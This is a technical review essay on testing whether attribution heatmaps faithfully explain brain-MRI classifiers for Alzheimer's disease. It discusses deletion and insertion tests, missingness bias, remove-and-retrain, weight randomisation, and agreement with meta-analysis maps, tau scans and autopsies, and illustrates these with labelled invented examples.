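A deletion test removes patches from an image, from highest to lowest attribution score, and records the model's confidence in the diagnosis after each step. If the scores are faithful, confidence should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so confidence should rise quickly.

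The usual summary is the area under the confidence curve (AUCC), which is the average confidence over the whole test. Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion. Here are two invented heatmaps for the same scan:

| Share of patches deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | AUCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Heatmap B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

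Heatmap A is better, but its 0.40 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If deleting patches in random order also gave 0.40, the heatmap would be no better than chance at identifying the patches that drove the prediction.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines two measures for a one-step version of the test. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction falls when the top few features are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those features are kept. For a table of region scores, an engineer could delete the top three regions to measure comprehensiveness, then restore them and delete everything else to measure sufficiency.

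### Why a hole is not a neutral change

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of brightness values, so a removed region has to be filled with something, often black. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of black patches on a network trained on ordinary photographs. When they blacked out patches of a picture of a flatworm, the network responded to the pattern of the patches, and its answers included a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle and a cliff dwelling. Once a quarter of an image was black, the network's answers usually had little to do with the picture.

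This makes a deletion test unreliable. Jain and colleagues found that deleting the patches an explanation method had picked out for this network changed its predictions at about the same rate as deleting random patches. With a vision transformer, they could leave out the tokens for deleted patches instead of filling the patches in. Deleting the patches picked out by the model's own explanations then changed its predictions clearly more than deleting random ones.

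Black may be an especially bad fill for a deleted hippocampus, because it could look like fluid, and so like extreme atrophy. Deleting the region the model relies on most might then raise the logit for Alzheimer's disease.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a similar failure on brain MRI in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Their classifier correctly labels a scan "tumor" but switches to "healthy" when they black out patches that don't contain the tumour. The classifier is a vision transformer, so that architecture alone doesn't prevent the problem when patches are blacked out instead of dropped.

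They measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after random deletions:

Bias = Σ over classes of *p*′ × ln(*p*′ / *p*)

Here *p* is a class's share of the predictions on intact scans and *p*′ is its share on damaged ones. If "healthy" goes from 50% of predictions to 90%, the bias is 0.37. If the shares don't change, it is 0.

One way to correct a deletion test is to leave the classifier unchanged and adjust its logits with a simple linear formula. The formula is fitted so that the model gives its original answer on scans with randomly blacked-out patches. This takes little computation, but in some of those scans the patches cover the tumour, and the fitting still treats "tumour" as the right answer. The correction could therefore hide some of the real effects of deletion.

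The same bias might explain an odd result from Akter and colleagues, whose classifier distinguishes three types of brain tumour. For pituitary tumours, the normally trained version had a deletion score of 0.07, which looks excellent, but an insertion score of only 0.43. For meningiomas, it had a poor deletion score of 0.69 and an excellent insertion score of 0.96. If the network tended to classify damaged images as meningiomas, its confidence in meningioma would stay high in both tests and its confidence in pituitary tumour would stay low, whatever the heatmaps highlighted. Scores for random deletion would help settle this, but Akter and colleagues don't report any.

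### Four ways to delete a patch of breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the choice of filling affects deletion and insertion tests. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained a vision transformer on 792 samples and used 116 for testing. They then ran the deletion and insertion tests on seven explanation methods, removing 5% of the patches at a time.

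They removed patches in four ways. Black filling and white filling used values ten standard deviations below and above the average brightness, outside the range of any test image. Minimum-intensity filling used the darkest value in the same image. Attention masking excluded the patch from the softmax, so its weight was zero and the other weights grew proportionally to sum to one. For example, if three patches have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, masking the first leaves the others with 0.73 and 0.27.

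These are the deletion scores for random order and three of the methods:

| Order of deletion | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM beats random order by only 0.008 with black filling, but by 0.176 with attention masking. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM designed to be more faithful, does slightly worse than random with black filling. An engineer who tried only black filling could have concluded that none of these explanations was useful.

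The random score for black filling suggests why. Poolpol and colleagues average the scores over the three classes, so a model that gave the same three probabilities for every image would score 0.333, because the probabilities add up to 1. The random score of 0.355 is close to this, so the first few black patches probably destroyed most of the model's ability to tell the scans apart.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the methods perform much like random order under fixed-intensity filling. Their figures support this for black filling, but with white filling Grad-CAM has a clear lead of 0.077. Minimum-intensity filling separates Grad-CAM from random order almost as well as attention masking does. For this model, a constant fill value seems to do the most harm when it never occurs in a real scan.

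The tests don't settle which method is best. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tie on deletion with attention masking. Grad-CAM scores slightly better on insertion (0.637 to 0.621), and gradient attention rollout does when only the first 30% of deletions count (0.110 to 0.117, where lower is better).

Part of the lead over other methods also comes from using a map specific to the diagnosis being tested. Ordinary attention rollout scored 0.413, but it is at a disadvantage because it produces the same map for every diagnosis, while the test measures confidence in only one. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than rollout's. The region weights in Parcel2Progression would have the same disadvantage in a deletion test.

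The classifier was right for only 57% of the test samples. Poolpol and colleagues argue that faithfulness concerns the learned model, not the task, so an explanation should describe a bad model as accurately as a good one. They are right, so the low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison. But as they acknowledge, the ranking may not hold for stronger models. A classifier that detects lesions reliably may rely on a few patches, and a different method might then perform best.

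### Removing and retraining

Another way to deal with unfamiliar holes is to train a model on images that have them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test, called remove and retrain (ROAR). Researchers delete the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image, train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy. They repeat this for several amounts of deletion, with five training runs for each. If accuracy falls a lot, the deleted pixels contained information that the rest of the image couldn't replace.

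Retraining the model after deleting pixels can give very different results from deletion alone. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ranked the pixels of small photographs with integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The retrained models stayed as accurate as the original until 70% of the pixels were deleted.

But the retrained model is not the one that made the prediction. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures how much features matter in the dataset more than how much they matter to a particular model. Suppose a classifier for Alzheimer's disease relies entirely on the hippocampus. If researchers delete the hippocampus from every scan and retrain, the new model can learn to use the amygdala and the ventricles instead, and its accuracy may barely change. A high attribution score for the hippocampus would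 then look wrong, even though it correctly described the original model.

ROAR also favours smooth heatmaps, which *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) calls blurriness bias. Deleting scattered pixels leaves neighbours that contain much the same information, while deleting the pixels highlighted by a smooth map removes whole areas. In the experiment with small photographs, Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the researchers' own method, but the two scored similarly once the researchers smoothed their maps. The bias should matter less for region scores, because every region is a solid block, but large regions would still have an advantage over small ones.

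The opposite experiment is to retrain a model on only the highlighted region. *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026) does this after a Grad-CAM analysis, using a 96 × 48 × 64 voxel box around the medial temporal lobe. If the retrained model performs well, the box contains enough information for a diagnosis, but the whole-brain model may not have used it.

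### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and recomputing the heatmap for the same scan. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't reflect what the model learned. For example, the gradient of the model *f* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ is 3 for the first input and 1 for the second. If random weights turn the model into *f* = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂, the gradient changes to 0.2 and 0.9, as it should.

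In a related test, researchers train a second model on shuffled labels and compare its heatmaps with the original model's. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), these tests showed that guided backpropagation maps depend little on the training data or the weights.

Sanity-check results depend on the images and the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. Passing is also weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful, because the heatmap can change with the model's weights and still highlight the wrong region.

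The weight-randomisation check makes sense for the final table of region scores as well as for the heatmap, because large regions could have the highest summed scores even with random weights. If the top ten regions stay the same after randomisation, the table mostly reflects how the atlas divides the image.

### Planting the evidence

All these tests would be easier to interpret if researchers knew which regions the model should use. To make this possible for Parcel2Progression, Venkatesh and colleagues created 10,000 artificial volumes, each with 16 separate spheres and cubes as parcels. Half the volumes are normal apart from noise and an occasional faint change in one parcel. In the other half, two to four parcels have been strongly altered in size, brightness or texture. The model learned only from the labels "normal" and "abnormal", which didn't identify the altered parcels.

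Venkatesh and colleagues then compared the parcel weights with the true alterations. In normal volumes the weights were spread out, while in abnormal ones the highest weights fell mostly on altered parcels, and more severe alterations tended to get higher weights. They plot how often the top *k* parcels include an altered one, but don't give the rates as numbers in the main text or the appendix. The exact rates matter because a larger *k* makes it easier to include an altered parcel by chance. If three of the 16 parcels are altered, one randomly chosen parcel will be altered 19% of the time, and five randomly chosen parcels will include at least one altered parcel 71% of the time.

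The experiment is good evidence that the weights can reveal planted signals, but it doesn't show that removing a highly weighted parcel would change the output. If three parcels are strongly altered and any one of them is enough for the model to output "abnormal", removing the top one may change nothing. Venkatesh and colleagues could test this precisely by using their software to regenerate the same volume with that parcel left normal, but they don't report doing so.

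Real brains also pose a harder problem than this test. The artificial parcels don't touch, so the test avoids the shared border patches that Parcel2Progression relies on heavily in real scans. The software can also alter one parcel without changing the others, whereas atrophy in Alzheimer's disease is correlated across regions.

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, controlled where the evidence for a prediction lay by changing what the model had to predict, while leaving the scans unaltered. They used about 45,000 brain MRIs from the UK Biobank, a large health study. A model can estimate an ordinary target such as hippocampal volume from the size of the ventricles, so they statistically removed the part of each measurement that other brain structures could predict. What remained should be visible only in the measured region.

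To check whether the model's predictions depended on the target region, researchers removed that region from the scans. The predictions then explained almost none of the variation between people. This result strongly supports the design, so the researchers could treat any heatmap that highlighted other regions as wrong.

Grad-CAM often failed to place the right region among its top three. LRP frequently highlighted unrelated regions, especially near sharp boundaries such as the edges of the ventricles. Siegel and colleagues suspect that this comes from the rules LRP used to pass relevance backwards, and the rules they name correspond to both settings of β that Böhle and colleagues tried. The most reliable method was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many copies of the scan with random noise added.

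Gradient × input also did well, although it gave the least repeatable region rankings in Eitel and Ritter's study. The two studies used different networks and tasks, but the contrast is another reason not to treat stability as evidence of faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues didn't test transformers.

### When two regions carry the same evidence

Correlated atrophy can make a faithful score fail a deletion test. In the earlier example, a patient has two shrunken hippocampi, and either one is enough for a logit of 2. Shapley values give each side half the credit, but deleting only one side leaves the logit unchanged.

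But Shapley values lose information too. Here are three models that all give this patient a logit of 2, and would give 0 if both hippocampi were healthy:

| Model | Fall after replacing left | Fall after replacing right | Fall after replacing both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either side is enough | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Each side adds 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Both sides are necessary | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 and 1 |

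The Shapley values don't distinguish these models. Suppose a neurologist notices that a blemish makes the left hippocampus look smaller than it is. The top model's diagnosis would stand without the blemish, but in the bottom model the blemish could be responsible for the entire logit. To know which model she has, she would need the deletion results, including the one for both sides together.

Deleting regions cumulatively also helps. In the model where either hippocampus is enough, the logit starts at 2. Deleting the left hippocampus, then the right hippocampus, then the cerebellum gives logits of 2, 0 and 0. If the cerebellum is wrongly ranked second, the logits are 2, 2 and 0. Both rankings give the same logit after the first deletion, so later deletions are needed to tell them apart. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes the same problem in satellite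 images, where one type of land often appears in several places.

Real regions are usually only partly redundant. *TempShap* (2026) tested partial redundancy with two equally noisy copies of one signal. Deleting one copy at a time accounted for only about half of the pair's combined contribution. Each deletion still had some effect because two noisy measurements are better than one. This shortfall disappeared when the correlation between the copies was only 0.20.

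Researchers who use Shapley values also have to choose how to treat correlated regions. Suppose a model uses only the left hippocampus, but the left and right always shrink together. Marginal Shapley values fill in an absent region without regard to the regions that are present, so they give the left side all the credit. Conditional Shapley values infer the absent region from those present. Since either side is enough to infer the other, they split the credit equally.

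*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that marginal values describe the model's formula, while conditional values can reveal hidden dependencies between features. Marginal values are the correct choice here for identifying what drove the prediction, because changing the right hippocampus would not change the output. However, computing them requires running the model on brains with one shrunken and one healthy hippocampus, which it never saw in training.

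### Deleting whole regions from a brain scan

A sound deletion test for a table of region scores would have four parts:

1. **Separate data.** If the ranking describes a group of patients, researchers should test it on different patients.
2. **Realistic removal.** They should replace the region with healthy-looking tissue, or leave out its tokens if the model can work without them.
3. **Groups of regions.** They should delete each region alone, then left and right together, then the top regions cumulatively.
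4. **A comparison.** They should compare each change in the logit with the change the scores predict, and with the effect of deleting other regions of similar size.

In a recent brain study, Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked MRI features were sufficient for the prediction. They ranked the features on 70% of the ADNI test data and ran the test on the other 30%. In one version, they masked every thickness measurement except the temporal pole's and kept all the non-MRI data. A result like this needs to be compared with one from the non-MRI data alone, because memory tests and genetic data could support the diagnosis without the temporal pole measurement.

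*Many Brains, One Geometry* (2026) shows a good way to remove tokens, though it uses functional MRI, which measures brain activity, rather than structural scans. The researchers sorted 379 regions into nine groups and removed one group at a time by blocking its tokens in every attention layer and in the final pooling. They note that setting a region's input to zero isn't the same, because the model would still make a token from it. They then tested whether performance fell consistently across participants.

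Parcel2Progression would suit this kind of test. Its training left out random parcels, so scans with up to about seven missing should resemble those it was trained on. An engineer would have to delete each border patch from every parcel it belongs to, and account for any change in the logit that comes only from the increase in the other parcels' weights.

For models that need a complete image, researchers could use software that generates realistic brain scans. *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (2025) replaces damaged tissue, such as a stroke lesion, with healthy-looking tissue. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) compares several models that change the volume of one region in ADNI scans, and measures how much other regions change unintentionally. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) edits the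 volume of the ventricles, also in ADNI scans.

These tools could make a deletion test much more realistic, but they can't isolate a region completely. The skull doesn't change size, so a larger hippocampus must take space from something else, probably the fluid around it. If the logit falls, some of the fall may be due to the change in fluid. The generated scan can also lose the patient's own features. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* found that one version of its model produced similar images for different people when editing face photographs, and that two standard quality measures didn't detect the problem.

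Additive models such as Zhang and Tang's RegionFM need a different test, because setting a region's term to zero only confirms that the model adds its terms together. A more informative test would replace the hippocampus in the scan with a healthy one, rerun the segmentation software and the encoder, and check whether only the hippocampus term changes.

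## Does agreement with known disease patterns show that an attribution is right?

Agreement with known disease patterns makes an attribution plausible but is only weak evidence that it is faithful, because this check compares region scores with the disease, not with the model's behaviour.

Researchers make the comparison in five main ways, and a match means something different in each:

| What researchers compare | What a match can show |
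|---|---|
| Top regions with published papers | Somebody has linked these regions to the disease |
| An average heatmap with a map pooled from many studies | The heatmap covers areas where patients typically lose tissue |
| A region's score with its volume | The score rises as the region shrinks |
| Region scores with tau scans or autopsies | The scores follow the disease process, not just tissue loss |
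| Heatmaps with later decline | The heatmaps contain information about what happens next |

### Finding papers that support the top regions

The easiest check is to list the top regions and look for papers that link them to Alzheimer's disease. RegionFM shows how little this can prove. For each of its region groups, Zhang and Tang took the average contribution in patients and subtracted the average in controls. These groups had the largest differences:

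| Rank | OASIS-1 | NACC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parietal, without the precuneus | Lateral temporal |
| 2 | Lateral temporal | Ventricles and other fluid |
| 3 | Cerebellum | Frontal |
| 4 | White-matter hypointensities (dark patches) | Parietal, without the precuneus |
| 5 | Frontal | Cerebral white matter |

Neither list includes the medial temporal lobe, where atrophy typically begins. Zhang and Tang don't discuss its absence, and they conclude that the literature supports their findings. They cite a study that found faster shrinkage in the lateral temporal and lower parietal cortex in people with MCI, and another that linked larger ventricles to cortical atrophy.

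The lists may still describe the model correctly. RegionFM has separate groups for the left and right medial temporal lobes, while its other groups combine both sides. If each medial temporal group contributed 0.3 and the lateral temporal group 0.5, the lateral temporal group would rank first, even though the medial temporal lobes together contributed 0.6. The model may also rely partly on other regions that shrink at the same time, which would lower the medial temporal lobes' contributions.

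Almost any list of groups would have passed this check. About nine of the 15 groups contain structures from the sequence of atrophy that Planche and colleagues worked out. The ventricles bring the count to ten, and the cerebellum and white-matter abnormalities, on which Zhang and Tang cite papers, bring it to 12. Five groups drawn at random would include an average of four with support in the literature, and all five would have support 26% of the time.

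Zhang and Tang are more cautious about the cerebellum and white matter. One study they cite linked cerebellar volume to cognition in people with MCI, but not to later decline. Another found that the cerebellum shrank faster than normal in Alzheimer's disease and in MCI that progressed to it. White-matter abnormalities can also come from ageing and damaged blood vessels, so they aren't specific to Alzheimer's disease. That may be why white matter appears in the OASIS-1 list, since that dataset included patients with cognitive impairment from any cause.

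In other papers, the attributions match known disease patterns even more loosely. *Automated detection of Alzheimer's disease* used Grad-CAM to list the top 12 regions for two kinds of scan, separately for people with and without the disease. The left postcentral and precentral gyri, which handle touch and movement, came first and second in all four lists. Alzheimer's disease usually spares both until late. On MRI, nine of the 12 regions were the same for people with and without the disease. The paper still emphasises the temporal lobe, which also appears in the lists, and says this aligns with established research.

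Alzheimer's disease also has more than one known pattern that an attribution could match. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues describe two when they interpret their feature rankings. The protein amyloid builds up early in the lateral temporal, posterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex, while tau starts in the medial temporal lobe and spreads to the temporal and parietal association cortex. Together, these patterns cover much of the brain's surface. Even the visual cortex, which scored highest in BRIDGE, has some support. Of the 40 patients with unusual forms of the disease in *Relationship between tau-PET and quantitative susceptibility mapping in atypical Alzheimer's disease*, 24 had a variant that mainly affects vision.

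Scoring agreement with a number isn't necessarily a stricter test than citing earlier studies. *PredatorNet* measures the share of a heatmap's total importance that falls inside a rough mask of the hippocampus, on a 7 × 7 grid. If the mask covered ten of the 49 cells, a uniform heatmap would score about 20%, so a score of 30% would be only about ten percentage points higher than that of a heatmap that favors no region.

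### Overlap with a map from 77 studies

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, used a much better reference, a single map made from a meta-analysis of 77 brain imaging studies that together reported 773 locations affected by Alzheimer's disease. The map was independent of the classifiers' scans, which came from ADNI, because none of the 77 studies depended on ADNI.

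They trained five types of convolutional network on scans of 250 patients and 252 healthy controls. The best was 87% accurate. They then measured how well its heatmaps overlapped with the reference map, using the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (voxels in both maps) / (voxels in map A + voxels in map B)

Suppose the reference map has 100 voxels and the heatmap has 80 above the importance cut-off. If they share 45, the Dice coefficient is (2 × 45)/(100 + 80) = 0.5. The coefficient ranges from 0 for maps with no voxels in common to 1 for identical maps.

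| Map | Best Dice overlap |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM combined with guided backpropagation) | 0.54 |
| LRP | 0.50 |
| Linear model, activation patterns | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that deep networks produce more meaningful representations than linear models, but this depends heavily on which map represents the linear model. The 2022 preprint, *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, used the linear model's coefficients, which are its weights for each voxel. That map scored 0.48, barely below LRP. The 2023 journal version used activation patterns, which show how strongly each voxel varies with the model's output, and the gap became much larger.

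The scores are also the best of many attempts. In the preprint, the researchers averaged the heatmaps of all 502 participants, made 850 versions of the average with different smoothing and cut-offs, and reported the version that overlapped most with the reference. Choosing the settings this way raises the score of any map, even a meaningless one. It would be fairer to choose the settings on half the brain or half the studies and report the overlap on the rest.

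The harder question is what a trivial map would score. The networks received only grey matter, so their heatmaps had little opportunity to highlight anything else. Suppose the reference map lies entirely within the grey matter. A "heatmap" that highlights all the grey matter would then get these scores:

| Share of grey matter in the reference map | Dice for highlighting all grey matter |
|---|---|
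| 10% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.46 |
| 40% | 0.57 |

The 0.55 is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the reference map. If the reference covered 38% of the grey matter, the trivial map would score as well as integrated gradients, but if it covered 10%, integrated gradients would score much higher.

A faithful heatmap can also get a low Dice score, because a network can make the diagnosis without using every region that the disease affects. Suppose a network relies only on the hippocampus, which makes up 10 of the reference map's 100 voxels. A heatmap that highlights exactly those 10 voxels scores 20/110 = 0.18. An unfaithful heatmap that covers the whole disease pattern would score much higher.

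### What control maps score

Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, included the controls that make such a comparison interpretable. They trained networks on 854 people with dementia and 854 matched healthy people, and the networks reached an AUC of 0.908. They averaged the LRP heatmaps of the patients whom the networks classified correctly, and compared the average with a meta-analysis map. As controls, they repeated the comparison with heatmaps from a model trained to predict sex, a model with random weights, and randomised images.

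They also ran a deletion test. For each set of heatmaps, they masked the highest-scored parts of patients' scans over 20 rounds and measured how far the dementia model's prediction fell.

| Heatmaps | Similarity to the meta-analysis (1 is perfect) | Average fall in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia model | 0.64 | 0.231 |
| Sex model | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| Random weights | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Randomised images | 0.12 | −0.001 |

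The dementia heatmaps matched known disease patterns best, which is evidence in their favour. But a network that had learned nothing scored 0.40, well over half their score. Someone who saw only the 0.40 might have taken it for moderate agreement with known disease.

The deletion test separated the heatmaps far more clearly. Leonardsen and colleagues call it somewhat circular, because it's unsurprising that the regions highlighted by the dementia model's own heatmaps matter most to that model. But a test of faithfulness should use the model that made the prediction.

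In both the average heatmap and the meta-analysis, the most important regions were the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the parahippocampal gyrus. The hippocampus was not among them, which surprised the researchers. They think this is most likely because the network detects gaps around shrunken structures and LRP spreads relevance over a wider area than the structure itself. They may well be right, but if finding the hippocampus would have counted as confirmation, its absence should count at least a little against the heatmaps.

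### Correlation with the volume of the hippocampus

Comparing each person's score with their own anatomy is a more demanding test than comparing averages. Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021), in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, trained a network on 663 people from ADNI. They then added up the LRP relevance in the hippocampus for each person in a German cohort that included healthy people and people with MCI or dementia. This sum had a correlation of −0.87 with hippocampal volume, so people with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there.

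This is a strong result, but part of it would appear even if the heatmaps showed nothing specific about the hippocampus. LRP distributes the model's output across the image, so people the model classifies as ill tend to have more relevance overall. They also tend to have a smaller hippocampus. In the German cohort, its average volume was 6.5 ml in healthy people and 4.6 ml in people with dementia. Suppose the heatmaps reflected only the diagnosis, giving the hippocampus a relevance of 1 in every patient with dementia and 0 in every healthy person. Given how much volumes varied within each group, the correlation between relevance and volume would still be about −0.76.

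Dyrba and colleagues checked for this by correlating hippocampal volume with relevance in the whole brain, and found a correlation of −0.62. This is weaker than the −0.87 for relevance in the hippocampus, so the hippocampal score does contain something more specific, though less than one would infer from −0.87 alone. Analyzing only patients removes much of the problem, and Böhle and colleagues found a correlation of −0.56 when they did this.

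The correlation also varied between training runs. Across ten networks trained on overlapping parts of the ADNI data, the median was −0.84, but the weakest was −0.44.

If the score follows volume this closely, the network may add little to a measurement of volume. In the three cohorts that Dyrba and colleagues used for validation, the network separated people with dementia from healthy people with AUCs of 0.913, 0.950 and 0.953, while hippocampal volume alone reached 0.917, 0.927 and 0.943. The researchers acknowledge that this indicates "a limited value" for such networks in detecting Alzheimer's disease, although the networks might be more useful for telling different dementias apart.

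They also tested the model's behaviour directly by halving the brightness of a 30 mm cube of grey matter in one healthy person's scan, to imitate atrophy, and moving the cube around the brain. The predicted probability of disease rose most when the cube was in areas that the average heatmaps also highlighted. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the correlation, but it comes from a single person, and the researchers call it preliminary.

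### Tau scans and autopsies

Volume measures the damage the disease has done, but many conditions can shrink the hippocampus. Tau PET uses a radioactive tracer that binds to clumps of tau, one of the two proteins that define Alzheimer's disease. According to *Multimodal Three-Class Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026), tau usually starts in the medial temporal lobe and spreads to other parts of the cortex in a fairly standard order. Tau PET therefore looks like an ideal reference for region scores.

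However, tau and atrophy don't match region by region as closely as this suggests. *A Quantitative Analysis of Multimodal Biomarkers in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) found that more tau in any one region was associated with lower volumes in all the others, even after adjusting for age and sex. A parietal score could correlate with parietal tau simply because sicker people have more tau and more atrophy everywhere.

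An MRI scan also can't show all the tau. *Structural MRI signature predicts tau staging in Alzheimer's disease* predicted tau levels from regional thickness and volume in 378 people from ADNI. The predictions separated high from low tau with an AUC of about 0.89 in the regions that tau reaches last, but only 0.70 in the region it reaches first. If an MRI model's scores don't match early tau, the reason may be that the evidence isn't visible in the scan.

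Training a model on tau scans avoids this problem but makes the comparison less independent. *Deep learning detection of informative features in tau PET* found that its heatmaps highlighted the hippocampus, the parahippocampal gyrus and other regions where patients had significantly more tau than controls. The heatmaps therefore agree with a simpler analysis of tau scans, but this doesn't show that they would agree with another kind of evidence about the disease.

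Autopsies provide the most direct evidence because pathologists can grade the disease in each region under a microscope. *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer's disease dementia assessment* compared an MRI model's regional scores with such grades in 110 people. The association was strongest in the temporal lobe, amygdala and hippocampus, which is encouraging because nobody used the autopsy grades to choose the regions the model relied on. But as with tau scans, a general difference between mild and severe cases could produce much of the association.

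*Disease-driven domain generalization for neuroimaging-based assessment of Alzheimer's disease* reduced another problem, the gap between scan and death, by including only people scanned within a year of dying, which left 23. For six regions, the researchers correlated the model's attention with the severity of three kinds of damage: amyloid deposits, tau tangles and plaques. They didn't adjust the p-values of these 18 correlations for the number of tests. If there were no real associations and the tests were independent, there would be about a 60% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level.

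Training also partly determined the attention, because the researchers rewarded the model for making each patient's attention resemble the average heatmap for that patient's diagnosis. This may improve accuracy, but it pushes the attention for all patients with Alzheimer's disease towards the same pattern. Autopsies are most valuable for showing how patients differ, so this model is poorly suited to comparison with them.

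### Predicting later decline

If a heatmap shows real disease, it might help predict who will get worse. Leonardsen and colleagues tested this on 1,138 people with mild cognitive impairment, 304 of whom later developed dementia. They summarised each heatmap as 64 numbers. Using the dementia model's prediction alone, they identified who would have dementia five years later with an AUC of 0.889. Adding the 64 numbers raised the AUC to 0.903, a small but statistically significant improvement (*p* = 0.035).

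The heatmaps therefore contained some useful information that the prediction did not. But the 64 numbers may reflect details of the patient's scan, which even an unfaithful heatmap can preserve. Repeating the analysis with heatmaps from the random-weight model would show how much of the improvement came from what the network had learned.

Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging-Based Dementia Diagnosis*, tested eleven explanation methods and found a similarly small benefit. They used clinical data and the imaging model's probability to predict which people with MCI would develop dementia. Adding a heatmap score raised the AUC from 0.785 to 0.795 for the best combination of model and method, in a test group of only 56 people. The score was the average of the whole heatmap, so even a large improvement would not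 show whether the heatmap highlighted the right regions.

### When the average is right and the patients are wrong

Most of these comparisons use averages over a group, but a neurologist needs a correct table for one patient. Suppose patient A has lost tissue mainly in the hippocampus and patient B mainly in the parietal cortex, and the model detects each correctly. A faulty explanation method swaps the two heatmaps:

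| | Hippocampus | Parietal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, tissue loss | 10 | 2 |
| Patient A, heatmap | 2 | 10 |
| Patient B, tissue loss | 2 | 10 |
| Patient B, heatmap | 10 | 2 |
| Average tissue loss | 6 | 6 |
| Average heatmap | 6 | 6 |

The average heatmap matches perfectly, although both patients' heatmaps are wrong. A more realistic failure is a method that gives every patient roughly the same heatmap, with the hippocampus ranked highest. Its results would agree well with a meta-analysis, because most patients have the typical or limbic-predominant pattern. But it would be wrong for the about 17% of patients with hippocampal-sparing disease, for whom a neurologist might need the explanation most.

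Martin and colleagues acknowledge that group heatmaps can be compared with known regions, but that individual heatmaps have no such reference because atrophy varies so much. Their results also show that heatmaps can look plausible overall and still disagree. Most methods highlighted areas linked to Alzheimer's disease, such as the hippocampus, ventricles and cingulate gyrus, but the top 10% of pixels from two types of network trained on the same side-view slices had little or no overlap.

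Averages can also leave out the model's mistakes. Leonardsen and colleagues included only correctly classified patients in their average heatmap. The heatmaps of patients misclassified as healthy were indistinguishable from those of healthy people, so a neurologist checking them for missed cases would have found nothing wrong.

### Making the comparison harder to pass

The best argument for anatomical checks is that a mismatch still gives researchers a reason to investigate. Martin and colleagues left the skull in their scans and checked whether the heatmaps highlighted anything outside the brain. High scores there, or along the brain's edge, could be a sign of a shortcut like the one in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. A mismatch doesn't identify the cause, which could also be a misaligned atlas, an unusual patient or a real discovery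 about the disease.

Some invented figures show how a match can be much weaker evidence than a mismatch. Suppose half of all attributions are sound, and 90% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones match something in the literature. A match then raises the probability that an attribution is sound from 50% to only 53%, while a mismatch lowers it to 33%. With a stricter test that 60% of sound attributions and 10% of unsound ones pass, a pass raises the probability to 86%, and a failure lowers it to 31%, about the same as a mismatch did.

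Researchers can make the test stricter by fixing the comparison before they compute any heatmaps:

1. They choose the reference map, the atlas and the rule for pooling scores. If they need to tune a cut-off, they do it on separate data.
2. They name regions that should score high and regions that should score low, and decide what result would count as a failure.
3. They run the same comparison on control maps, including one from a model with random weights and one that highlights all the grey matter.
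4. They compare each patient's region scores with that patient's own tau scan, and then with other patients' tau scans.

Zhang and Tang could have tested RegionFM by predicting that the two medial temporal groups together would rank in the top three and that the cerebellum would stay out of the top five. The second prediction would have failed on OASIS-1, where the cerebellum ranked third. The first could have turned out right or wrong, so it would have been a real test.

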